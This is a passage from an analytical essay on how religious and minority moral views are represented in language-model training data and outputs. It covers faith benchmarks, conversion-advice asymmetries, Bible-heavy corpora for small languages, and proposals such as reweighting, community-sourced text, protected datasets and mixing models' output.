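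The researchers belong to the Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI, whose members come from Baylor, Brigham Young University (BYU), Notre Dame and Yeshiva. Deseret News (2026) lists their affiliations as Baptist, Latter-day Saint, Catholic and Jewish, and quotes a member from Notre Dame who says that AI "actively excludes religious voices". BYU's announcement of the benchmark features a keynote speech by a senior Latter-day Saint leader. The paper itself doesn't interpret the results as anti-religious bias. The researchers' interest in the subject is a reason to look closely at the choice of questions, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

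That choice favours a few traditions. Of the 41 questions in the final benchmark that didn't come from WildChat, 26 came from Latter-day Saint materials and the rest from Protestant, Catholic and Jewish contributors. None came from Muslim, Hindu or Buddhist partners, although about 45% of the world's people follow those faiths.

The scoring also can't distinguish mentioning a religion from expressing a religious view. A model could get full marks by ending every answer with a suggestion to see a priest, even when the user is a Hindu asking what to do for a dead father. The benchmark measures whether default answers leave religion out, not how accurately a model can explain *shraddha*, the Hindu rites for the dead, or any other religious duty.

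### When the user brings up religion

Models write at length about religion once a user raises it. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, another team from the consortium (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) asked 20 models for their thoughts on changing religion. The imagined user had belonged to one group for life and now felt drawn to another. The study covered all 182 possible changes between 14 groups, including atheists and agnostics. GPT-5.4 rated each answer from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging), and its ratings agreed closely with those of six human raters on a sample of 28 answers.

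For each religion $r$, the researchers calculated the average rating for joining it, $J_r$, and for leaving it, $L_r$. The difference

$$\Delta_r = J_r - L_r$$

is zero if models are equally encouraging in both directions. It also cancels out any general tendency to agree with the user, since the user is drawn to the change in every case.

No model was symmetrical. On average, models favoured joining over leaving most strongly for Catholicism, the Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism, and least for Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism. All 20 models favoured Catholicism and disfavoured Jehovah's Witnesses. The odds that a model would encourage someone to leave were 58% higher for Jehovah's Witnesses than for Catholicism, and the odds that it would encourage someone to join were 67% lower.

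Atheism's low position complicates the idea that models are simply secular. A model can leave religion out of marriage advice and still respond more warmly to an atheist drawn to Sikhism than to a Sikh drawn to atheism. The absence of religion from ordinary advice is therefore poor evidence that a model is hostile to it.

Unequal treatment isn't necessarily unfair. Some religions don't seek converts, and some make leaving hard. Model responses that discouraged joining the Jehovah's Witnesses often mentioned shunning, the practice of cutting off former members. Israelsen and colleagues take no position on which differences are justified. They tested an artificial situation in English and gave the models no information about the user beyond the two religions.

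### How models portray particular religions

Earlier research on religion looked mainly for hostile stereotypes. In 2021, Abid and colleagues found that 66% of GPT-3's completions of a prompt about Muslims referred to violence, compared with 5% to 15% for other religious groups. That result is now of historical interest, because GPT-3 lacked the preference training that later assistants receive.

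A 2025 study by Seth and colleagues, summarised in *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (Khan, Umer and colleagues, 2026), found that models over-represented Hinduism in stories about life events in India. Models may therefore seldom mention Hinduism in general advice to an English-speaking user, yet over-represent it at the expense of India's Muslims, Christians and Sikhs when a prompt refers to India.

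Khan, Umer and colleagues also asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok for financial advice in 432 simulated conversations. The adviser and the client were each Christian, Muslim, Hindu or non-religious, and the client wanted help with shares, a house or life insurance. Only 12% to 18% of the answers were free of religious framing. Even non-religious clients often received advice that appealed to the adviser's faith. These models don't avoid religion in general, and a stated faith can prompt them to mention religion where it has little relevance.

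A model can readily mention a religion without understanding it. In *Sacred or Synthetic?*, Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues (2025) tested models on rulings from particular schools of Islamic law. Every model did worse in Arabic than in English, even though Arabic is the language of the Quran and of most classical Islamic scholarship. This may be because the models reason less well in Arabic or have seen fewer modern explanations of the rulings in it.

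### Why differences between models suggest a role for post-training

Israelsen and colleagues divided the variation in the ratings of advice about conversion into four parts:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| The religions the user is leaving and joining | 30.2% |
| How encouraging a model is in general | 14.8% |
| How particular models treat particular religions | 21.1% |
| Unexplained | 34.0% |

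The third row matters most here. Buddhism, for example, looks almost neutral on average only because models disagree about it. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured it, while GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and two Chinese models strongly disfavoured it.

Developers draw much of their pretraining text from the same web. If that text alone determined the advice, different models should treat a given religion roughly the same way, apart from chance. Their disagreements suggest that something specific to each developer also matters, and fine-tuning and preference training are obvious candidates. The researchers therefore "suppose" that post-training plays a crucial role.

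This inference is reasonable but indirect. Pretraining corpora also differ between developers. Wingate and colleagues suggest that Grok's tendency to mention religion may come from posts on the social network X. The experiments on reward models also found that Llama and Gemma had different values before any preference training. The largest explained part of the variation, 30.2%, is a pattern that models share, which could come from training text they have in common, widely known facts about the religions, or training on one another's output. The study is evidence that post-training plays a role, but it can't show how large.

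### Where the available text is mostly scripture

In many small languages, religious views are overrepresented rather than underrepresented, because Christian organisations have produced much of the existing text.

*Modeling the Sacred* (Hutchinson, 2024) discusses an audit of an early version of MADLAD-400, a multilingual corpus built from Common Crawl. Across 498 languages, the audit found significant amounts of Bible text in 141, Jehovah's Witness material in 37, and Latter-day Saint material in two. It reported no significant amounts of the Quran in any language.

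The Bible is convenient for researchers because it is available in more than 2,000 languages, often in careful translations, and its numbered verses make it easy to match sentences across languages. Islam has about nine tenths as many adherents as Christianity, but Muslims have traditionally been much more cautious about translating the Quran. The amount of a religion's scripture in a corpus therefore depends partly on its attitude to translation and its missionary work, as well as its number of followers.

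A single book can dominate a small corpus. An English Bible has roughly 750,000 words. In a language with a million words of usable text, a translation of similar length would make up about three quarters of the total.

Research on Ghana's languages also depends on religious texts. *A Systematic Review of NLP for Ghanaian Languages* (Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) covers 36 studies of language technology for the country's 73 living indigenous languages. Twelve used religious texts as a main data source. Nine of these relied on the Bible, two on a collection drawn mostly from the Jehovah's Witness magazines *Watchtower* and *Awake!*, and one largely on Seventh-day Adventist study books. Most of the available datasets are religious or very small. Other researchers have collected tweets, news and volunteers' translations, but mostly for Twi, the dominant variety of Akan.

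These are research datasets, many of them for machine translation, so they don't show exactly what is in a commercial model's training mix. About seven in ten Ghanaians are Christian, so Christian text isn't foreign to most of them. But a Bible translation is a modern rendering of what ancient authors wrote, so it doesn't show how a Ghanaian Christian decides who should pay for an uncle's funeral, or what a Muslim or a follower of a traditional religion would say about it.

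Anchoring a model to such a corpus would preserve this imbalance. Suppose a New Testament makes up most of the text in the language of a hunting people like the Koyukon. Keeping all of it in every round of training would preserve the language's grammar and Paul's letters, but not the people's beliefs about what a hunter owes an animal he has killed. Anchoring could even favour the views that displaced local ones. Hutchinson cites linguists who argue that successful evangelism replaces or transforms traditional beliefs, although some communities have used Bible translations to keep their languages alive. The Anindilyakwa people of northern Australia reinterpreted the missionaries' Christianity, and a standard Bible translation wouldn't capture that reinterpretation either.

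Some evidence suggests that training on scripture has little effect on a model's output. For Meta's Massively Multilingual Speech project, Pratap, Tjandra and colleagues trained speech recognition models on recordings of the New Testament in 1,107 languages (*Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages*, 2023). They then checked whether the models inserted religious words when transcribing ordinary speech. For each of 51 languages, they listed words at least twice as common in the New Testament data as in Common Crawl. They compared how often these words appeared in the models' transcripts and in transcripts by models trained on people reading Wikipedia articles. The rate was only 0.7 percentage points higher for the models trained on scripture.

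The word lists were crude. The English list included "you" and "they", and a Mongolian speaker found that most of the suspect Mongolian words were ordinary vocabulary. In Persian, the models wrongly produced the words for "Jesus" and "spirit", but only four times in the whole test.

This is good evidence that a model can learn the sounds and spelling of a language from scripture without biasing its transcripts toward scripture. It is much weaker evidence about moral views, because a transcript has to follow what the speaker said, while a language model answering a question about a funeral has to generate the content itself. If most of its training text in that language is scripture, it has few other local sources to draw on, though it may also transfer ideas from English. Researchers could test this by asking the same moral questions in languages whose training data contains different proportions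 of scripture and comparing the answers with those of local people.

### Three explanations for religious silence

English has an enormous amount of religious text, but models seldom mention religion when they give ordinary advice in English. There are three main explanations for this.

Sparse text is the explanation closest to premise 3. Religious answers to secular-sounding questions may be rare in English, even though the language has centuries of scripture, sermons and theology. A person who asks an online forum how to save a marriage will probably get more replies about counselling than about prayer, and a model could learn that pattern. This explanation would also fit the finding that human text from one website rarely affects a model's output in the style of another, which suggests that sermons would do little to change the advice a model gives.

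A lack of text doesn't fully explain the skew, because models answer differently when someone names a faith. The financial advice study found this, and *Benchmark Chrétien de l'IA 2026* (Graham and Noble, 2026), a test of 46 models for an evangelical organisation, also reports that scores on ethics change significantly when the question adds "according to Christianity". The models have evidently learned some Christian ethics that they don't use by default. This may not be true of *shraddha* or the traditions of small peoples, where a lack of text remains a plausible cause.

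A second possible explanation is developer caution. A company with both religious and nonreligious customers has reasons to avoid sounding preachy, and it could train this caution into a model without writing a rule about religion. For example, annotators might prefer therapeutic language, or a general instruction to be neutral might make religious suggestions less likely. Wingate and colleagues found almost no mention of religion in OpenAI's and Anthropic's descriptions of how their models should behave. This is evidence against an explicit policy of silence, but training could still have an indirect effect. The disagreements over conversion also suggest that developers' choices affect how models handle religion.

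The third explanation is that models follow a defensible norm of not presuming faith. A user who asks how to cope with regret may be a Muslim, an atheist or someone who has just left a strict church. A doctor or school counsellor who knew nothing else about that person would probably not begin with repentance either. People who want religious guidance can ask for it, and many do. Christianity Daily's *Islam Accounts for 45% of ChatGPT’s Religion-Related Requests, Christianity 34%* (2026) reports an OpenAI estimate of about 70 million religion-related requests a week.

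The best reply to this norm is that a model can mention religion without presuming it. Models already suggest therapists to people who may dislike therapy, and they could suggest clergy in the same way. According to Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026), the AllFaith researchers themselves want models to recognise when religion is relevant without assuming the user wants it.

A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a mention of religion is worth $b$ to a user who welcomes it and costs $c$ to one who doesn't. If $p$ is the probability that the user welcomes it, the mention does more good than harm when

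$$p > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

If an unwelcome mention does as much harm as a welcome one does good, $p$ has to exceed 50%. If it does three times as much harm, $p$ has to exceed 75%. An unwelcome brief suggestion probably does little harm, while an unwelcome answer built around prayer could do a great deal. The probability differs between countries and questions, so the same default could be right for most users in the Netherlands and wrong for most in Nigeria.

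Unlike the other two explanations, the norm could justify the silence without having caused it. A model might produce little about religion only because its training text contained little about it, and this could still be what most users want. Researchers would therefore need separate evidence about what caused the silence and whether it is right. The table lists three tests of the causes and the results each explanation predicts.

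| Test | Sparse text | Developer caution | Norm against presuming faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have base models continue advice conversations, then compare the finished assistants | Religion is already rare in the base model | Religion becomes rarer after post-training | Religion becomes rarer after post-training |
| Let the user mention a faith in passing | Relevant mentions rise less for faiths with little text | Mentions stay rare | Mentions rise for every faith |
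| Have reward models score pairs of answers that differ only in a religious suggestion | Little difference in scores | The suggestion lowers the score for all users | The suggestion lowers the score only if the user gives no sign of faith |

Existing studies come closest to the second test. They are evidence against the idea that models are cautious about religion in general, because models readily discuss it once a prompt names it. But those prompts stated a faith outright or asked for a Christian answer, which is a much stronger cue than a passing reference to Friday prayers. The studies also mostly covered large, well-documented religions, so they can't show what happens when there is little text about a religion.

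Whether a model's silence about religion is a fault depends on how religious suggestions affect users. Researchers could recruit people in several countries who have a real problem, randomly give them answers with or without a brief religious suggestion, and later ask how much the answer helped. If religious users benefited and others hardly minded, the norm would be a weak justification for the present default. If many users found the suggestion intrusive, a model that rarely mentions religion could be serving people well.

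## What a more representative anchor would require

Whether a model's failure to mention religion is a fault depends on what the model should represent. Similarly, the human text that anchors the model is skewed only relative to some standard, and text that is skewed by one standard may be representative by another.

### Four possible standards

The argument against relying on anchoring compares the corpus with the world's population. That is one of at least four standards a developer could adopt:

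1. Each view has the same share of the text as it has of the world's people.
2. Each view has the same share of the text as it has of the model's users.
3. Every view has some minimum amount of text, however few people hold it.
4. The model can state any view accurately, with its holders' reasons, when someone asks.

In the earlier worked example, 20% of people held a view and 2% of the relevant text expressed it. That corpus falls 18 percentage points short of the world population standard. If only 5% of the model's users hold the view, the corpus falls 3 points short of the user standard. If the minimum is a few thousand documents, the corpus probably meets it. Judging whether the model meets the fourth standard requires testing what it writes, not just measuring the view's share of the text.

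*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model can be pluralistic. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a stated population would. An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer to a question. (The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time.) A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from whatever perspective the user requests.

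The goal of matching the text to the world's population, or to users, is distributional pluralism. This is useful for simulating surveys, but it can produce odd advice. About 15% of the world's people are Hindu, so a model that matched the world would give a Hindu answer to roughly 15% of questions about what the living owe the dead, including questions from Muslims and atheists. Sorensen and colleagues point out that a general assistant such as ChatGPT also has no obvious target population.

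The user standard has some appeal because a model's answers affect its users most directly. But it gives no weight to the quarter of humanity that is offline, and it can make a model's failures seem acceptable. If a model handles a group's language or outlook badly, fewer people in that group will use it, and the standard will then require less text from them.

A minimum presence for every view helps with Overton pluralism, since a model has to learn a view before it can present it. Someone still has to decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues suggest polling people and setting a minimum level of support, possibly with further restrictions for safety. If the threshold is too low, the model could present a fringe claim as the equal of a well-supported one. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present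 several perspectives. Post-training may therefore be able to produce this behaviour without changing the corpus, if the model has already learned the views.

Accuracy on request corresponds to steerable pluralism. It doesn't require views to appear in any particular proportion in the training data, but the text about a view has to include the reasons for it, not just its name. It also doesn't help users who have never heard of a view and so can't ask for it.

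### Three hard cases

The table applies each standard to a tiny tradition, a majority view that denies other people's rights, and a view that few people hold but that appears on many web pages.

| Standard | The Koyukon duty to respect a killed animal | A majority's view that a minority may not worship in public | Effective altruism |
|---|---|---|---|
| World population | Almost never appears in answers | Appears as often as people hold it | Needs a smaller share of the text |
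| Users | Could vanish if few Koyukon use the model | Depends on who uses the model | Needs a smaller share, unless its members are heavy users |
| Minimum presence | Probably needs more text | Has enough text, but the minority's view must have enough too | Has enough text |
| Accuracy on request | Needs text that gives the hunters' own reasons | The model must be able to explain it | Probably met already |

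Proportional text and proportional answers would affect the Koyukon very differently. They are a people of 3,000, or about one in every 2.7 million people in the world. Their proportional share of a 15-trillion-token corpus would be about 5.5 million tokens, which may well be more than they have ever published. But if the model's answers were proportional too, it would express a Koyukon view about once in 2.7 million answers.

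Another problem, which Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge, is that a distributionally pluralistic model repeats common opinions more often even when they are harmful. If 70% of a country's people would ban a minority's worship, a model matched to that country would support the ban 70% of the time. They suggest excluding unreasonable answers first, but a view with 70% support would easily pass a threshold based on polls. The developer could exclude it only by making a moral judgment, and a similar judgment could exclude an unpopular religious duty.

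Answering accurately on request is more defensible here, since members of the minority may want to understand why their neighbours support the ban. But a developer still has to decide whether the model should write propaganda for the ban.

The best basis for an anchor seems to be a minimum presence for each tradition, combined with an accurate account of it on request. This protects small traditions without requiring anyone to count their adherents, and it doesn't penalise a movement for writing a lot. A corpus could meet this standard with 45% of its text in English, but not if it contained nothing written by Koyukon hunters.

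### Collecting text that people have already written

The most direct way to change the anchor is to find more text. Common Crawl is well placed to do this because many developers rely on its archive. It cites a Mozilla Foundation study of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023, which found that at least 64% had trained on filtered versions of the archive. Common Crawl's Web Languages Project has invited speakers of other languages to suggest websites since December 2024, but its account of the project gives no figures for how much text this has added.

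Common Crawl's stated aim is also narrower than representing people. Its executive director writes in *Q2 2026 Update* that the dataset should be "representative of the open web" (Skrenta, 2026). A dataset could meet that aim perfectly and still contain nothing from people who don't publish there.

Many languages have little digital text to collect. *Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2025) cites an estimate that "digital language death", or exclusion from the digital world, affects roughly 95% of languages. Having few speakers isn't the only cause. Bengali is the seventh most spoken language but was not among the top 50 languages into which companies translated their products and websites in 2020.

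Machine translation could fill the gap cheaply, but it carries over the original writers' views and can lose rare forms of the language. In one of Vanmassenhove's earlier experiments, repeated training of translation systems eliminated *présidentes*, the French word for female presidents.

Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, shows what a developer can do with existing multilingual text. About 40% of the pretraining data for its first version was in languages other than English. *Apertus* (2025) reports tests covering 94 languages, with a focus on African and Eurasian ones. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) compares the newer version with Qwen3.5-9B, a similarly sized Alibaba model. The newer Apertus trails by 13 points on tests of knowledge in English, but by only two or three on multilingual and cultural tests.

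Those results include school science questions, instruction following and translation. A model could do well on all of them and still give an American answer, in fluent Amharic, to a question about caring for elderly parents. Apertus's developers publish its training data, so researchers could count the texts that express a given view and then test how the model answers.

### Giving scarce text more weight

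Developers can also use some documents more often than others in training. OpenAI did this with GPT-3, whose training covered Wikipedia about 3.4 times and less than half of its filtered Common Crawl text. If a view has corpus share $q$ and developers use each document expressing it $w$ times as often as the others, its share becomes

$$q' = \frac{wq}{wq + 1 - q}$$

Raising a view from 2% to 20% of the relevant text requires a $w$ of about 12. Unlike anchoring alone, this raises the level at which repeated training settles, because the view makes up a larger share of the human text.

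Repetition also protects against accidental loss. In the earlier example, where each round uses a random 10% of the human data, having 12 copies of each of the five documents would cut the probability that a round includes none of them from 59% to about 0.2%.

But 12 copies of an essay contain the same arguments as one, and a model trained on them may memorize the wording instead of learning to apply the view to new cases. Repetition also amplifies any flaws in the text. If a language's written record is mostly a Bible translation, giving it extra weight would make the model's sources more scriptural without making them more local. And if nobody has written a view down, $q$ is zero and reweighting cannot increase it.

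Developers can weight a language far more easily than a view, because software can identify Hindi but can't reliably identify an argument for *shraddha*. Giving Hindi text more weight would also give more weight to Hindi writing by reformers who reject the rite.

### Whether local text changes moral answers

Sorensen and colleagues predict that training a model on more data from a population should make it represent that population better, because the training objective rewards matching the training text. The evidence on whether this holds for moral views is mixed.

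*Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) compared the responses of successive Gemma and OpenAI models with people's answers to the World Values Survey. As the models became more capable, their match with local values clearly improved in some languages, such as Portuguese, but changed inconsistently in others. Mohammadi and colleagues tested smaller, older models and found no convincing evidence that multilingual models captured moral differences between cultures better than monolingual ones.

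Changes to the training text provide more direct evidence. *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026) cites DeepSeek-V2, whose developers filtered out text that reflected views specific to the United States, after which the model did worse on tests of alignment with American views. It also cites research in which training on text in a culture's dominant language made a model's responses fit that culture better.

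*The Echoes of Multilinguality* (2024) uses 237 fill-in-the-blank statements based on the World Values Survey to trace how models' cultural values shift during fine-tuning. A test also has to compare the models' new answers with those of local people, because a shift doesn't necessarily bring a model closer to their views.

The most detailed test of added local text is by El Mekki, Atou and colleagues (2025), in *NileChat*. They continued the pretraining of a small Qwen model to serve speakers of Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Their new text came from three sources:

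1. A larger model, Command R+, translated 5.5 million English educational pages into the dialects.
2. The same model wrote stories, essays, reviews, blog posts and conversations from the perspective of 1,200 personas, which the researchers based on Egyptian and Moroccan participants in the World Values Survey.
3. A search engine found about 110,000 pages on Egyptian culture and 30,000 on Moroccan culture.

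The finished model, NileChat, answered questions about both cultures much better than Qwen's own assistant of the same size. Its score on Egypt rose from 2.9 to 5.7 out of 10, and its score on Morocco from 2.3 to 5.9. On the World Values Survey, its answers moved closer to local people's on most of 13 topics, but not on religious values in Morocco, political participation in Egypt, or, in either country, an index of how people rank self-expression against economic and physical security.

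This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much human writing contributed, because models wrote or translated most of the new material and El Mekki and colleagues didn't train a version on the retrieved pages alone. The personas also came from the same survey the researchers used as the test. The study therefore shows that developers can steer a model toward known survey answers with text written for that purpose. This is selection in favour of a view, the case in the worked example where $k$ exceeds 1.

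The scoring also favours majorities. For each question, a model earns the proportion of participants who chose the same answer. If people split 60 to 40, a model that always gives the majority's answer scores 0.60, while one that gives each answer as often as people do scores an average of

$$0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$$

A model can thus improve its score by never expressing the minority's view. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) used models to simulate individual survey participants and found a related trade-off between matching a country's answers and keeping the variety among its people. Adding local text could make a model match different countries more evenly while moving it further from the minorities within each one.

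*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) reports a less encouraging case. The study asked 12 models ten questions from international values surveys and plotted their answers on Inglehart and Welzel's two dimensions. AceGPT, a model further trained on Arabic text, refused to answer a question about national pride and so had no valid position. When the study substituted a neutral answer, AceGPT was closest to countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe, with no Arab country nearby.

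The experiment can't establish the researchers' conclusion that AceGPT did not move toward Arab values. AceGPT's developers built it from Meta's Llama 2, which was not among the 12 models, so there is no baseline for measuring movement. In addition, all the questions were in English, although the additional training was in Arabic.

Their results on measurement are stronger. For each model and question, they calculated

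$$\text{noise-to-signal ratio} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}+\sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

The ratio's numerator is the variation between repeated runs plus the variation between prompt wordings, and its denominator is the variation between models' average answers. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases, so a small change after local training could come from the wording of the test. The ratio is less informative about the Western lean that models share, because it compares models with one another and not with countries. Every model that Nguyen and Ahmad could place was on the self-expression side.

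In a better experiment, researchers would train copies of one model on equal amounts of human text from different communities. They would then ask each copy open-ended questions in the local language and have members of that community judge the answers. Another copy, trained on local text about unrelated subjects, would show whether any improvement came from fluency alone.

### Asking communities for text and judgments

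When a view has never been written down, someone has to ask the people who hold it. Developers could pay them to write or record their reasoning, or to judge a model's answers. If these people also helped choose the questions, the results would be less likely to reflect only what outsiders find interesting.

*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) shows how the design of such a project can shape the result. Its annotators must pass attention checks and answer oppositely worded questions consistently. Its topics must receive broad attention in the target culture and reveal differences between cultures. These rules remove careless answers and trivial topics, but they also favour what makes a culture look different. A duty to care for one's parents might be excluded because so many cultures share it, and a small group's concern might be excluded because it gets little attention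 in the wider culture.

Choosing who speaks for a group is harder still. *LKValues* (2026) set out to align models with Sri Lankan values, but the country has no official list of them. The researchers therefore surveyed people in Sinhala, Tamil and English and used the results to define their categories. Tamil speakers could influence which values counted as Sri Lankan, but the training data and benchmark are only in Sinhala and English.

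A survey at least includes ordinary people. Elders, clergy or activists could explain a tradition in more depth, but they may leave out members who disagree with them. A developer who wanted text on *shraddha* could commission priests and get an excellent defence of the rite that omits the views of reformers who reject it and of daughters whose families expect a son to perform it. Recording each contributor's role and disagreements would help more than merging everyone's answers into one official position.

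Anchoring makes consent unusually demanding because the same text is meant to stay in every future round of training. A Koyukon elder might teach a rule to young hunters and still object to a company keeping a recording of it permanently. Before contributing, people need to know that if they later withdraw permission, the company can delete the recording, but earlier models will have learned from it and their output may already be in the next training set.

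Developers may lose little overall by leaving out sites that block crawlers. Common Crawl cites a 2025 study which found that doing so had almost no effect on how much general knowledge models acquired. But the loss may be greater for rare moral views, because general knowledge appears on many sites and a rare view may appear on only one.

### Protected datasets

In the ICML position paper *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) propose a more permanent solution, in which governments, policymakers and academic institutions build datasets that are kept separate from machine-written text, guaranteed to contain real data, and representative of culture. They note that the leading AI companies already hold many uncontaminated datasets, but mostly in languages with plenty of text.

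The main reason Jarvis and colleagues give is that when a community has little human-written text, a small amount of machine-generated text can outweigh it. They also expect such communities to feel pressure to produce synthetic text themselves, because their share of the data would otherwise shrink as others generate more. A community could then maintain the amount of text in its language while losing the human writing that made the text worth preserving.

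They also argue that contamination with synthetic data increases the amount of data needed to reduce error. In a simplified theoretical model, cutting the error to a tenth requires ten times as much data if all of it is real, but a hundred times as much if 10% is synthetic. Real data is expensive to collect, so poorer communities would be least able to afford the extra data.

Jarvis and colleagues' own experiment gives only weak support for the claim that languages with little text online suffer first. They added generated sentences to sets of sentences in several languages and measured how predictable each set was to GPT-2, a model from 2019. Predictability changed most for Swedish and Polish. Both have far more text online than Albanian, which was also tested, so scarcity evidently wasn't the only factor. The researchers call the result preliminary.

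The proposal to protect data is sound whether or not that claim is right, because no one can recover human text once it is indistinguishable from machine text. Detection software is a poor substitute. Jarvis and colleagues warn that it can mistake unusual but authentic language for machine output, and so remove the writing that most needs protecting.

Sequestering a dataset doesn't make it representative. An archive of English web pages from 2015 would contain very little AI-written text but would preserve the web's skew. Jarvis and colleagues say that how to build culturally representative datasets is a key open question, but they don't define "representative". A minimum amount of text from each community would be a more achievable goal than matching the proportions of the world's population, because institutions could start with the groups that have almost no text.

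### Mixing several models

Developers who can't get more human text might use output from several models instead of one, hoping that each supplies what the others lack. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, tested this with Dolly, a collection of about 15,000 questions and human-written answers. They fine-tuned two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on three kinds of answers: the original human ones, answers from a single Llama model, and a mix from four models by different developers.

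Models fine-tuned on a mix of four models' answers predicted human text better and kept a wider vocabulary than those fine-tuned on Llama's answers alone. The effect on variety of meaning was smaller. The four models' answers differed in wording but had similar content, and Schaffelder and Gatt attribute this similarity partly to the general questions in Dolly.

The mix also differed greatly from human data. The researchers measured the perplexity of each fine-tuned model's answers, which is higher when the original Llama model assigns them a lower probability. For the smaller model, average perplexity was 1.30 before fine-tuning, 1.38 after training on the mix and 2.68 after training on human answers, so the mix produced only about 6% of the increase that human answers did. For the larger model, the figure was between 5% and 18%, depending on which models supplied the answers in the mix.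 Higher perplexity can reflect errors as well as variety, and the study covered only English and didn't examine values.

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, studied mixing over repeated rounds. They began with identical copies of a small model and divided a set of Wikipedia text equally among 1, 2, 4 or 16 of them. In each round:

1. Every model trained on its portion of the data.
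2. Every model generated new text.
3. The researchers pooled and shuffled the new text, then divided it equally among the models for the next round.

A single model trained on all the data did best at first but soon deteriorated. Over ten rounds, groups of four models had the best average score at predicting real Wikipedia text. Groups of 16 started badly but improved, and with a larger model they did best overall. Having several models still helped when the researchers replaced 10% of the generated text with original Wikipedia text each round.

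This is good evidence that several models can slow the loss of information, at least in small systems. But the models differed only in which random portion of the same text they had trained on, and the researchers judged success by how well the models predicted more text from that source. Hodel and West write that, without human intervention, models can at best preserve the original distribution. Mixing therefore reduces retention loss but does not narrow the coverage gap.

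A simple formula shows the limit. If model $m$ supplies a fraction $w_m$ of the mix and a view has share $p_m$ in its output, the view's share of the mix is

$$p_{\text{mix}} = \sum_m w_m\,p_m$$

A view's share in a mix of several models' outputs can't exceed its highest share in any one model's output, so a view missing from all of them will be missing from the mix too. If a view appears in 0%, 0%, 1% and 3% of four models' answers, mixing those answers in equal parts gives 1%, which is better than the first two models but worse than the fourth.

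Mixing should therefore help most where developers' choices have made models differ. The models that gave advice on changing religion disagreed sharply about Buddhism, so a mix would include both warmer and cooler responses to it. Mixing should help least where models miss in the same way, as Chinese and American models both seem to when their answers are compared with Chinese survey answers. Zhang and colleagues found that a new model learned little about an assigned value even from samples from 21 models, while asking one model for deliberately different answers worked much better.

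Models trained on the same sources can still supply views missing from their default answers, if someone asks for them. But if all those sources lack a view, at least one model has to learn it from something else. Hodel and West recommend more models for particular communities, and a system called Modular Pluralism already combines a general model with community-specific ones. A Koyukon model could add a hunter's reasons to the mix, but only after Koyukon people had agreed to write or record them.
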